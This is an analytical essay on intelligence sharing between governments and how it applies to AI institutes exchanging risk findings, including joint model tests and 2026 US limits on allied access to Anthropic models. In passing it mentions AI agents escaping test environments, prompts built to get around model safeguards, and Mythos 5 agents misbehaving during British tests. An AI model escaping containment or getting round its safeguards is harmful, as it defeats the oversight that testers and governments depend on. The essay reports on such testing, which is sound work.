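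Partners can forgive each other instead. Tuinier and colleagues recommend a somewhat forgiving version of tit-for-tat, in which each side mostly copies the other's last move but sometimes overlooks an offence. Forgiveness protects partners from their own mistakes, but it also weakens the deterrent against cheating. If a caught cheater returns to full sharing after a suspension, the suspension has to last more than five rounds at q = 0.2 and more than 20 at q = 0.05 to deter even a partner that cares about the future as much as the present. Brief suspensions alone are therefore not enough when detection is rare.

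Governments may forgive even serious offences. In 2013 it emerged that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken into the Belgian telecommunications company Belgacom. Belgium's oversight committee said trust had suffered, but its military intelligence service wanted to keep cooperating rather than become isolated. That was probably sensible for Belgium, which still needed its partners, but if governments behave this way, a threat to end all sharing is not very credible.

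Partners also gain unequally from sharing. Suppose a leading AI state and a weaker one can each gain 2 by cheating, but sharing is worth 4 more per round than silence to the weaker state and only 0.5 more to the leader. At q = 0.2, the weaker state must place a weight of at least 0.71 on the future, and the leader at least 0.95. The arrangement lasts only if both meet their thresholds, so it depends on the leader. If the weaker state adds a computing site worth 1.5 per round to the leader, and withdraws it when it catches the leader cheating, the leader's threshold falls to 0.83. If the leader would keep the site even after being caught, its threshold stays at 0.95.

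Governments have less reason to keep an agreement going if a change of government could end it. If each round brings a 10% chance that a new government will end the arrangement, even a perfectly patient state can give the next round a weight of at most 0.9. At q = 0.05, where the threshold is 0.95, sharing can't last. At q = 0.2 it still can, but only if each government would give the next round a weight of at least 0.93 before accounting for the risk of political change. Policy can also shift without an election, as it did when the White House made a short-lived request to keep new models from British testers.

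Competitors may withhold information because sharing it could put them at a disadvantage later. Tai's *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition* models two agencies in one government whose superior can shift support between them according to how capable each seems. Each agency wants the other's information but also wants more support for itself. The agencies cooperate relatively easily in the last period, when sharing can no longer affect a later allocation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, by contrast, cooperation is hardest in the last round because nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Allies that expect to need each other for decades are closer to the repeated dilemma, but governments competing for a lead in AI look more like Tai's agencies, since each may worry that what it shares now will strengthen a rival later.

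## Trust between governments, and control where trust is weak

American and British officials have passed each other intercepted messages for about eighty years, and services with much weaker ties exchange warnings about terrorists. This is more sharing than the theory of repeated exchange would suggest if governments rarely catch one another cheating. Walsh's explanation is that the stronger government often controls part of its partner's work, so it has less need to guess whether the partner is honest. Tuinier and colleagues put more weight on trust between professionals, who learn which partners they can rely on and accept the risk that remains.

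### Control: Walsh's theory of hierarchy

In a hierarchy, as Walsh describes it, the dominant state decides what the agreement means when something unforeseen happens. It can inspect the subordinate state's intelligence work and punish a breach, and the subordinate state has no right to retaliate.

Walsh expects governments to set up a hierarchy when each side can benefit from the exchange, defection by either side would do the other serious harm, and the dominant state can monitor and enforce the agreement at an acceptable cost. Suppose a partner's reports are worth 10 a year and a defection would do 40 in damage. If the chance of defection is 30%, the exchange is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the dominant state should refuse it. If inspectors who cost 3 cut that chance to 10%, the exchange is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. With a partner that has only a 5% chance of defecting, the exchange is worth 8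 without inspectors, and 7 with inspectors who remove the risk entirely. The dominant state should therefore want more control over less reliable partners.

The subordinate state gives up some freedom in return for intelligence, money or military protection. The dominant state might not share on any other terms, but the subordinate still needs some assurance that it won't be exploited. The dominant state can provide this by making itself vulnerable, for example by building listening posts jointly or by relying on the subordinate to cover a subject alone, which gives the subordinate something to withhold.

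Walsh's clearest case is West Germany. After the Second World War, Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German Army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt his operation under US Army supervision. His staff questioned thousands of people in displaced persons camps, recruited agents in eastern Europe and later ran listening posts. The Americans valued the reports because they knew little about the Soviet military. But some of Gehlen's staff had been Nazis, which left them open to blackmail, and American officials feared that West German politicians might accept neutrality in exchange for reunification.

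The CIA took over supervision of the Gehlen Organization from the Army and kept it after West Germany became a state in 1949. The CIA decided what the organization should find out, placed American staff in each department, received all the reports and insisted on learning who worked there. It also banned the organization from collecting intelligence inside West Germany. Army intelligence secretly watched the organization as well. These controls lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO, when the organization became the country's own foreign intelligence service. James Critchfield, the CIA official who had assessed the organization's value, later wrote that Gehlen would have had a much easier time with the CIA if the two sides had trusted each other.

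In return, West Germany got money, listening posts and the beginnings of an intelligence service. By the early 1950s the Americans had also stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals, and dozens of Gehlen's staff had served in the Gestapo or the SD, the Nazi party's intelligence service. This fits the theory poorly, because the dominant state had stopped enforcing a check meant to keep out people the Soviet Union could blackmail.

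Walsh finds hierarchy even in UKUSA, the post-war signals intelligence agreement between the United States and Britain, although most historians describe the two countries' intelligence relationship as close and almost equal. The United States paid most of the cost of joint collection, which gave it leverage, and American staff at British sites could see most of the raw intercepts. The United States wanted less control than in Germany because British interests were close to its own. A British leak would also have done less additional damage, since Soviet spies in Washington could already obtain some of the same secrets.

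The British evidence is weaker than the German evidence. The UKUSA agreement was still secret when Walsh wrote, so he inferred its terms from an earlier wartime agreement. Some of the features he counts as hierarchy, such as limits on how widely a government may circulate what it receives, bound both sides equally, and by that standard almost any careful agreement would count as hierarchy.

The American occupation could also explain the German case, since it let the United States impose what it liked. Walsh replies that the Americans could have collected the intelligence themselves, but chose to pay for a German organization that might betray them. This is a good reason to think they valued the partnership. It doesn't show that a state without an occupying army could get similar terms, and Walsh accepts that the same control over Britain would have required much larger concessions.

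### More cases, and a dispute about who is dominant

Webb (2010), in a review of *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, Walsh's later book, lists the four hypotheses it tests:

1. States share intelligence only when they have a lot to gain.
2. They share through "anarchic" institutions, which leave each state free to make its own decisions.
3. A state that fears its partner will defect tries to build a hierarchy.
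4. A hierarchy requires unequal power, but unequal power alone doesn't produce one.

The book finds mixed support for them. Its cases of American cooperation came out as follows.

| Partner | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in the cold war | Valuable intelligence, strong shared interests | Close sharing with little formal structure |
| France in the cold war | Less valuable intelligence, weak shared interests, doubts about reliability | No working relationship |
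| West Germany and South Vietnam | Valuable intelligence, serious doubts about reliability | Sharing, with American control over parts of the partner's services |
| Colombia, on drug trafficking | Moderate shared interests, American funding that rose and fell | Limited sharing |

Britain fits the second hypothesis and West Germany the third, so each of these hypotheses describes only some partnerships. Colombia supports the fourth, because the United States got only limited cooperation despite being far more powerful. The European Union is the book's only case without the United States, so most of the evidence comes from the behaviour of one unusually rich country.

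Webb, who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, objects that the United States isn't always the dominant partner. It sometimes badly needs information that very few others can supply, and its wealth then gives it less control. AI risk intelligence may be such a case. The US government has authority over most of the leading developers, but the British AI institute is much better funded than its American counterpart. If either institute wanted to inspect the other's work, it is hard to say which could insist.

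### Trust: image, culture and identity

Tuinier and colleagues think control explains too little. It takes people away from a service's real targets, because they have to keep records of what each partner has delivered and guard against the partner's officers. Control is also rarely complete. The Dutch domestic security service took considerable sums from the CIA in the early cold war but flatly refused some of its requests. Ethiopia's service kept substantial leverage over the United States between 2000 and 2010 despite American support.

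They also doubt that officials can reliably calculate the value of cooperation. Officials have incomplete information, imperfect memories and biases, and an exchange may prove useful years later in a way nobody expected. A service that constantly compares its gains with its partner's may create the distrust it was trying to manage.

In this account, trust means acting despite the possibility that a partner will do harm, because one expects it won't. This expectation depends on whether the partner seems trustworthy, a judgment that Tuinier and colleagues divide into three perceptions.

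The first is organisational image, or a reputation for competence. German codebreakers in the Second World War cooperated closely with the Finns, whom they admired, and much less with the Italians, whom they held in contempt. A service can also advertise its competence. In 2018 Dutch military intelligence announced that it had stopped Russian spies who were allegedly trying to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog. British and American officials joined the announcement, which let the Dutch show that they were capable and good allies.

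Trust between intelligence services depends partly on organisational culture, meaning their standards of behaviour. A service builds trust when it asks permission before passing on another service's report, because this shows that it follows the profession's rules. Disagreements over personal data and the treatment of terrorism suspects have weakened trust between the United States and some of its partners.

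Organisational identity is a sense of common purpose between intelligence services, and it produces goodwill. A service whose main job is to keep a ruler in power may struggle to find a common purpose with one that exists to inform foreign policy.

The 2022 article takes its examples from existing research, including studies of American craft brewers and Polish aviation firms. It doesn't systematically compare partnerships with high and low trust, so it can't show that trust caused the sharing. Cooperation may have led to trust instead, or a common enemy may have produced both. The Germans may also have cooperated with the Finns because Finnish intercepts were more useful to them.

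For a 2025 doctoral thesis, Tuinier interviewed 47 senior professionals from national services and European Union intelligence bodies. Goodwill helped cooperation most, particularly between individuals, and shared standards helped somewhat, but the EU's poor reputation in intelligence hindered it. The interviewees were evidently willing to criticize one another, which makes the findings more believable.

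The thesis has limits. People who work on cooperation have reasons to think well of it. EU intelligence bodies also have no special means of collecting secrets, so members risk less by sharing through them than they would by exchanging raw intercepts. Tuinier is a former army officer who served in Bosnia and Afghanistan and then worked on defence policy, according to Universiteit Leiden (2025). That background probably helped him get candid interviews, but may have made him more sympathetic to what he heard.

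The two explanations partly concern different people. Webb agrees with field officers that trust matters more than interests in day-to-day exchanges, but thinks shared interests matter most between nations. A liaison officer decides which foreign colleague to call, while a minister decides whether the two countries should be partners at all.

Control can also lead to trust. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, recalls that Britain doubted American security after the Second World War but shared intelligence anyway and helped the Americans improve. But Tuinier warns that strict hierarchy can stifle cooperation based on trust. With a new partner, a government could begin with close checks on a few items and relax them as the partner builds a record, which would reward good behaviour.

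### The rules that limit damage

Even close partners use rules to limit the harm from a mistake or a betrayal. Byman studied how the United States applies these rules through more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts from the United States and its allies. The interviews were anonymous and focused on problems, so they probably make the system look worse than it is. Most interviewees also said American sharing was valuable.

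Suppose an American intelligence agency discovers that AI agents can escape from a widely used test environment, and that a Polish government laboratory uses the same software. The agency would have to satisfy several rules before it could warn the Polish government.

**Release markings.** The analyst who writes a report marks who may read it. The strictest common marking for foreigners is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". It is meant to keep analysts from carelessly releasing something that reveals how the agency got its information. Under Intelligence Community Directive 403, the American policy on foreign release, agencies are supposed to keep restrictive markings to a minimum, but Byman found that NOFORN is close to the default in practice. Analysts risk punishment only for releasing too much. One foreign official found that information from their own service had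 come back marked NOFORN. The Polish warning would therefore probably be marked NOFORN at first, which would forbid sending it to Poland.

Within a government, originator control means that only the agency that produced a piece of information can approve its release, since that agency knows best what harm a leak would do. If several agencies contributed, each can block the release. If five agencies each independently approved 90% of requests, only 59% would get through. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created centres where agencies worked together, which unintentionally gave more agencies a say over what a visiting foreign official could read.

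American guidance allows seven working days to answer a request to share intelligence, though one official told Byman that the process can take a day or a month. Seven working days is a long time in AI testing. If an agency had asked to share SecureBio's preliminary test findings on an OpenAI model the day they were ready, and had received an answer on the seventh working day, an ally would have had one week to prepare for the model's release.

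**The third-party rule** applies originator control between countries. If the American report contains British intelligence, the United States has to ask Britain before it warns Poland. Poland then has to ask the United States before it warns Lithuania. The rule keeps the first sender's intelligence from reaching a government it doesn't trust, but each request adds a delay. Countries often have agreements with the United States but not with each other, so they send information through the United States. Japan and South Korea did this until 2016, when they agreed to directly share intelligence on North Korea's military and nuclear activities.

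The rule against passing on shared intelligence without permission can be especially harmful when the intelligence is a warning about AI. Agreements usually apply the rule to other organisations as well as other states, and the vulnerable system may belong to a hospital or a software company. The government that receives the warning could then need permission to tell the only people able to fix the problem.

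An agency can prepare a version of the report, which Americans call a tearline, that leaves out how the agency got the information. If this version leaks, the source is still safe. But editing and approving it often takes a long time, and the recipient can't easily judge its claims. Analysts could avoid some of the delay by writing the releasable version at the start, and Byman recommends training them to do so.

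**Security vetting.** Before sending secrets, governments want to know that the recipient's staff, buildings and computers are secure. The concern is reasonable for Poland, whose services Russian intelligence has penetrated many times since the cold war. Vetting slows a warning most when nobody has done it in advance. If the one person in a ministry who understands AI agents is new and has no clearance, the warning goes to somebody who is cleared to read it but can't assess it. Partners can improve their security to gain more access, as Japan did to obtain sensitive American equipment such as satellite tracking.

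Governments grade access to intelligence, giving their closest partners more of it, and sooner. This limits how many people could leak the most sensitive material. Governments partly enforce the grades through separate computer networks, which often don't connect even when both sides want to share. An official from one of the Five Eyes countries told Byman that sharing sometimes works better for Top Secret material than for less sensitive Secret material, because the signals agencies have exchanged Top Secret intercepts for so long.

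Byman proposes that some documents should become releasable automatically if nobody has ruled on them by a deadline. He accepts that more sharing will mean more leaks but thinks sharing too little probably does more harm, although he concedes that nobody can measure what better sharing would have prevented. Automatic release would suit the Polish warning, as long as it described the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. It would be reckless for a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, so in that case a missed deadline should send the decision to a more senior official.

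### How governments have damaged trust

A partner can cause great harm without breaking any rule, as Germany did when it gave the United States false reports on Iraqi biological weapons that rested on one source. Tuinier and colleagues call the American decision-makers who received the reports uncritical. But when a sender hides its sources, a recipient may not know whether a claim rests on one witness or five, and the claim can seem to gain support each time another country passes it on. Byman reports that some Australian analysts cite their government's decision to go to war in Iraq on incorrect American intelligence as a sign that Australia is losing its autonomy.

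Three governments' AI institutes might warn of a dangerous ability after reading the same developer's summary, and a fourth government could mistake their warnings for three separate findings. Governments that share warnings could prevent this mistake by stating how many independent tests support each one, which reveals very little about how the tests were run.

In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended its intelligence support to Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says the decision shocked NATO allies. The suspension damaged trust in a different way from a leak or a false report, by showing that a recipient could suddenly lose intelligence it depended on. In Walsh's theory the dominant state has to convince its partners that it won't exploit their dependence, and the suspension made that harder to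 believe. Many partners depend heavily on US intelligence. A 2016 study that Byman cites found that South Korea got 85% of its signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea from the United States.

Access to AI models has also been uncertain. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and later reversed the decision. A foreign institute that can't use a model can't easily check an American warning about it.

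Dutch doubts about the United States grew during 2025. In April, DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reported that the two Dutch intelligence services had not reduced their cooperation with the US, which one source said was essential on some matters. In October, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025), the heads of both services told de Volkskrant that they now decided case by case what to share and sometimes withheld information. Erik Akerboom, who led the civilian service, said they were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. Neither head could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States.

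The Dutch were worried about how the United States would use their intelligence. A recipient can keep a report secret, change nothing in it and still use it for something the sender considers unlawful. According to the Atlantic Council, Britain, Canada and Colombia may also have limited what they share about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because they doubt that American strikes on them are legal. The third-party rule doesn't help here, since the intelligence never leaves the recipient's government. A sender would have to set conditions on use and find some way to check that the recipient follows them.

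This problem is serious for AI risk intelligence because a report meant to help a partner government protect its hospitals may be just as useful to that government's own hackers, and the sender would probably never know if they used it.

None of these episodes ended a major partnership. Byman finds that cooperation recovered after almost all of the earlier American leaks he examined. In April 2026 Peter Reesink, the head of Dutch military intelligence, said the relationship with the United States was still strong, although European services wanted to rely less on Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*. But statements like his are weak evidence of what governments send, because a service can hold back its best reports while its officials praise the partnership.

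The Dutch case fits both explanations of sharing. The services still needed American help against Russia and China, so they kept cooperating, as a theory based on interests would predict. They became more selective when they began to doubt American standards, as Tuinier and colleagues would expect. But they could equally have become more selective because they calculated that misuse had become more likely, and two press interviews aren't enough to tell which it was.

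### Whether AI institutes can build the same ties

The research on trust concerns intelligence services, so it can only suggest what might happen between AI institutes, where most staff are scientists.

Technical agencies cooperate best. Byman found that collectors of the same kind of intelligence, such as intercepted signals, often find it easier to share with foreign counterparts than with other agencies at home. The FBI and Britain's Security Service, which have had fewer reasons to deal with each other, have weaker ties. This is encouraging for AI, because testers in different countries use similar software and can rerun one another's experiments. They can also judge a colleague's competence from published work, whereas an intelligence officer's best work usually stays secret.

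Professional culture is a bigger obstacle. Tuinier finds that intelligence services and scientific institutions disagree about secrecy and openness, and that cooperation between them needs people who are comfortable in both. A scientist builds a reputation by publishing, which an intelligence officer may regard as a breach of trust. An institute that publishes freely may receive few secret threat assessments, but one that adopts every rule of an intelligence service may struggle to hire scientists. A cyber agency could lend the institute a few officers with security clearance, who would learn what the scientists need and could vouch for them.

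Some intelligence chiefs want this kind of contact. In an interview with Defensie (2022), the Dutch defence ministry's magazine, Akerboom said he expected companies, scientists and perhaps even journalists to become part of the services' "trusted community". His military counterpart at the time, Swillens, added that Dutch companies developing key technology must share far more about its vulnerabilities.

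Institutes are less free to share information than intelligence services because they depend on developers. Two signals agencies can decide between themselves to exchange intercepts, because each controls its own. An institute may have tested an unreleased model on terms that require the developer's consent before it shares the results, and it needs that consent even if its scientists and the partner's trust each other. A partner may also wonder whether testers are lenient with a company they hope to work for. Institutes could reduce this suspicion by declaring their staff's interests and letting partners repeat important tests.

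Personal ties also take time to build, so Byman recommends longer postings for liaison officers. The American centre has no permanent head or new publications, so foreign scientists have fewer people to deal with and less work to judge. Political leaders can also overrule friendly institutes, as the White House briefly did over British access to new models.

Two institutes could start with a project modelled on the jointly built listening posts of the cold war. They could create a set of tests for dangerous AI capabilities in which each keeps half of the questions secret from the other, so that neither can run the full set alone. Their staff would have to work together regularly, and each institute would lose access to the other's half if the other left.

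Sharing would be harder if an institute found a serious danger in an unreleased model and the developer objected to warning other governments. If the institute warned them anyway, it might never be given access to another unreleased model. An intelligence service that had learned of the danger independently could tell an ally without asking the company. Institutes can therefore probably build enough trust to share methods and results that developers have cleared, but the most sensitive warnings will still have to go through intelligence and cyber agencies.

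## Sharing in small groups of chosen partners

Members of a small group can refuse to admit a government with insecure computers or different aims, and they can share less with a member that misbehaves. Intelligence services have worked this way since the 1940s, and AI institutes since November 2024. In 2026 the US government twice moved to restrict its closest partners' access to American AI models, despite long friendships and shared group membership.

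### What selection changes

Choosing partners reduces the risk of a leak because there are fewer recipients and they are more careful. With the same illustrative 2% chance of a leak per recipient as before, the risk of at least one leak is 8% for a Five Eyes member that tells the other four, 17% for a member of the network of AI institutes that tells the other nine, and 47% for a NATO member that tells the other 31. If the Five Eyes also vet each other well enough to halve each recipient's chance of leaking to 1%, their risk falls to 4%.

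Cheating is also easier to notice in a small group. Five governments form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and 32 form 496. Nobody in a group of 32 can follow what everyone else is sending, but officials in a group of five usually know what each partner can collect and can ask why it has stopped sharing.

A small group can punish a member without expelling it. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons, and in response the United States cut back the intelligence it sent. New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes, but the relationship took many years to recover. The dispute wasn't about how New Zealand handled secrets, so a powerful member can withhold intelligence to punish partners over other matters.

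A group that admits only chosen partners misses what outsiders know. Suppose it is considering two candidates, each of which would contribute ten reports a year. A report is worth 1 if it is new to the group, and a leak does 100 in harm. The first candidate, a close ally, has a 1% chance of leaking, but seven of its reports repeat what the members already know, so it adds 3 − 1 = 2. The second, an outsider, has a 4% chance of leaking, but only two of its reports are repeats, so it adds 8 − 4 = 4. The outsider is the better choice, even though it is four times as likely to leak. If a leak did 200 in harm, the ally would add 1 and the outsider would add nothing.

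The group could also admit the outsider and send it only the less sensitive reports. The network of AI institutes has no Chinese member, although Chinese companies build many of the open-weight models that institutes test. If an agent escaped from a Chinese developer's test environment, the network's ten members would probably learn of it from the victims or the news.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of wartime codebreaking. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to exchange intercepted communications, and they signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The agreement was so secret that Australia's prime minister did not learn of it until 1973, and Britain and the United States did not publish the text until 2010.

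The agreement covers foreign communications. The parties exchange intercepted messages, codebreaking results, translations, documents and equipment, along with what they know about how their targets communicate. They share all of this unless one party asks to exclude something and the other agrees. In practice, the United States often withheld intelligence from the Commonwealth members.

The members divide up the world, although the exact assignments are secret. Australia covers South and East Asia. Canada covers Latin America and listens to the interior of Russia and China, which its location made easier during the cold war. Britain's share includes Europe and Africa. This division saves a great deal of work and makes each member depend on the others for whole regions.

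AI testing is harder to divide by region. A country's location determines which radio signals it can pick up, but a tester in Canberra can question a model in a Californian data centre as easily as one in London can. Testing depends instead on whether the developer grants access, and one member of the alliance has authority over nearly all the leading developers. The other four can't offer coverage of their own regions in return.

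Partners outside the alliance receive less intelligence than its members. Norway, Denmark and West Germany became "third parties" to the agreement in the 1950s, which meant they cooperated with the alliance but did not automatically receive its intelligence. According to an internal document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the US National Security Agency can spy on such partners and often does.

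The five countries have mostly issued advice on AI. In April 2024 their cyber agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which explains how organisations can protect the AI systems they run, for example by keeping a model's weights in isolated storage. In June 2026 they issued a public warning about AI-assisted hacking. Neither document reveals much about what the agencies tell each other. They presumably exchange intercepts about foreign hackers who use AI, since the 1946 agreement covers such intercepts. The agreement does not obviously cover a test that an AI institute ran on a commercial model, so even this well-established exchange may leave out much of what governments know about AI.

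### Why NATO shares less than it proclaims

NATO has wanted to share more intelligence for over twenty years. Its leaders called for improvements at a 2002 summit in Prague, and an intelligence centre for the alliance opened in England in 2006. In 2016 they agreed to create an intelligence division under an assistant secretary general. Schütz (2023), in *Intelligence Sharing Practices in International Organizations*, argues that sharing has not kept up with these ambitions. This is a student project from Aalborg University that describes its own analysis as "surface-level", so its explanation is better treated as a hypothesis.

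Every state tries to share enough that its intelligence work doesn't suffer, without losing control of its secrets. The right amount differs between members of an alliance. Suppose NATO required every member to share half of its reports on Russia. A member with agents in Moscow would be risking those agents' lives, while a member that mostly summarises Russian newspapers would risk nothing and receive the same reports.

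Members have therefore given NATO little authority over intelligence. Schütz notes that the centre in England is based on a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding. NATO also decides by consensus, so a single member can block a reform. Members can easily imagine what they would lose by giving up control, while the benefits are vague, so they have little reason to delegate.

Instead, NATO members share intelligence in smaller groups, such as the Five Eyes or a bilateral arrangement between the United States and Poland. Schütz concludes from these groups that members have little trust in NATO's own channels and rely on American leadership in place of trust, as Walsh's theory of hierarchy would predict.

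This last step is weak. The UKUSA agreement dates from 1946 and NATO from 1949, so the Five Eyes can't have been a response to disappointment with NATO. Some of the evidence for American dominance is merely clerical, such as the United States storing the original treaty, and the project doesn't measure how much NATO members share. The argument about unequal risks doesn't depend on any of this, because even among 32 governments that trusted one another completely, some would still have much more to lose than others.

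The network of AI institutes is unequal in the same way. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models for years. As far as is known, most other members have worked mainly with publicly available models, so a rule requiring every member to share pre-release results would put nearly all the burden on those two governments.

### The network of AI institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the network's present name, which omits "safety", and Britain became coordinator. The announcement describes that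 role as helping to shape scientific work and mentions no power to demand anything from other members.

The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sets four priorities, beginning with research and testing. Members "plan" to share the most relevant results of their research "as appropriate", and each member decides for itself what is appropriate. A member can therefore withhold a result by not mentioning it, whereas the UKUSA agreement requires a government to get its partner's consent before holding something back. Because members have not promised to share any particular result, withholding one would not count as defection.

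The clearest evidence of what the members do together comes from three joint tests.

| Date | What they tested | Who took part | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, inventing facts that are not in a supplied text, and use of several languages | The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test | Small differences in method can noticeably change a score |
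| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts | Every member except the United States, with Singapore leading | Safeguards vary by language and type of harm |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Every member except the United States, with Singapore and Britain leading | How to design and score tests of agents |

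The second test depended most on having many members. Its languages included Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay and Telugu as well as English and French. The institutes translated the same prompts into each language and gave them to both models. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations and copyright infringement, and some included tricks to get around the models' safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

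The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied by language. An institute that works only in English could miss both problems. If it used an AI grader for Kiswahili and nobody on its staff could read the answers, it might record a dangerous answer as a refusal. Kenya can help catch such errors without a leading AI company or a large budget, which is a good argument for admitting members that look like free riders.

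In the third test, members used public tasks and a mix of open and closed models. They chose to focus more on the methods than the scores, since few institutes had much experience testing agents. This made the results easy to publish but less useful for identifying dangerous agents.

All three tests were designed to be low-risk. Members used models or tasks that outsiders could get, so a leak would have done very little damage, and most of what they exchanged belongs in the tier that Thurnherr would share by default. The tests are good evidence that ten governments can agree on methods and compare their work, but poor evidence that they would warn each other about a dangerous unreleased model.

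Members may pass one another more sensitive findings in private, though their public exchange doesn't show that they do. The mission statement doesn't rule this out, and the network's meetings bring together people who would know whom to contact. But the UK government describes only an exchange of knowledge about measurement and evaluation, which is also what the published tests contain.

The United States helped lead the first joint test, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and did not take part in the next two. It is still a member, but the other nine have shown that they can run a joint test without it, at least when the model is open.

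### Britain and the United States

The closest cooperation between AI institutes happens outside the network's joint tests. On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. They agreed to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges.

In late 2024 the two institutes went beyond a public model and jointly evaluated two unreleased ones, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published joint reports afterwards, so they must first have exchanged findings in private. This is the clearest known case of AI institutes sharing results that a company had reason to protect, and it fits Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies.

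Both developers had agreed to work with both governments, so neither institute had to breach confidentiality. The partnership has been less useful when the US government wanted to restrict access to a model.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

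The statement mentions no exemption for allied governments. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute had helped the US government and private groups test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The order concerned those safeguards. The US government apparently believed that somebody had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

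The dispute was therefore about a piece of AI risk intelligence, and the UK government had its own evidence to compare with the US government's. It is unclear whether the two governments compared evidence before the order. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, so allies may not have had much to examine.

At the start of June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency had become the first EU body to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The agency may have been using an earlier version that the order did not cover. The European Commission still objected, and its spokesperson said on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to CNA's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson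 says*. Later that month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, raised the ban with the Trump administration.

On 26 June, the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 by letting Anthropic give it back to more than 100 "trusted" US organisations. According to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), foreign citizens employed by these organisations no longer needed an export licence, but organisations not on the list still did. So a British engineer at an approved American bank could use the model again before a British government department could, unless the department obtained a licence.

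On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. Allied governments regained access at the same time as everyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attributed the relaxation to two weeks of work with Anthropic to bring the model into line with American interests.

It is unclear whether the British institute kept any access between 12 and 30 June. It certainly had access to Mythos 5 by late July, since that was one of the models whose agents misbehaved during its tests. The institute published this embarrassing finding within weeks of getting it. The Indian Express reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the decision to publish.

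An ally that depends on a model to find flaws in its hospitals' software can lose access overnight, whether the government excludes foreign testers deliberately or forgets about them. An oversight would therefore be almost as worrying for a partner as deliberate exclusion. The government issued this order in a hurry, and officials may have forgotten about foreign testers. The order also lasted only 18 days, so it is arguably a poor test of an alliance, but an exemption for allied testers would have taken one sentence.

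### The September request

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that an executive order ten days before the June order had already planned for the US government to see certain new models before any other "trusted partner". According to ITPro, the Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been policy for every new frontier model.

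A rule that the United States tests first can harm Britain when there is too little time before release, as is often the case. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release, and needed four for its preliminary findings and 18 for its final report. If American testers had taken the first two weeks, a British team working at the same speed could have produced preliminary findings but not a final report. If they had taken three weeks, it could have produced neither.

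Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without the British institute testing it. The institute's director wrote to Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials saw signs of a broader protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says instead that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House request. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

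The White House reversed its request in October after Narayan lobbied against it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his 12 October speech, in which he described weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including a meeting in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations. He also announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

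Britain's close friendship with the United States helped because British officials knew whom to call in Washington and British testers were doing work worth preserving. A country without either advantage would probably have waited longer for access. But the partnership only gave Britain a chance to argue for access and did not guarantee it. Asked about this, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

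### Pax Silica

Many of the same allies belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the early signatories.

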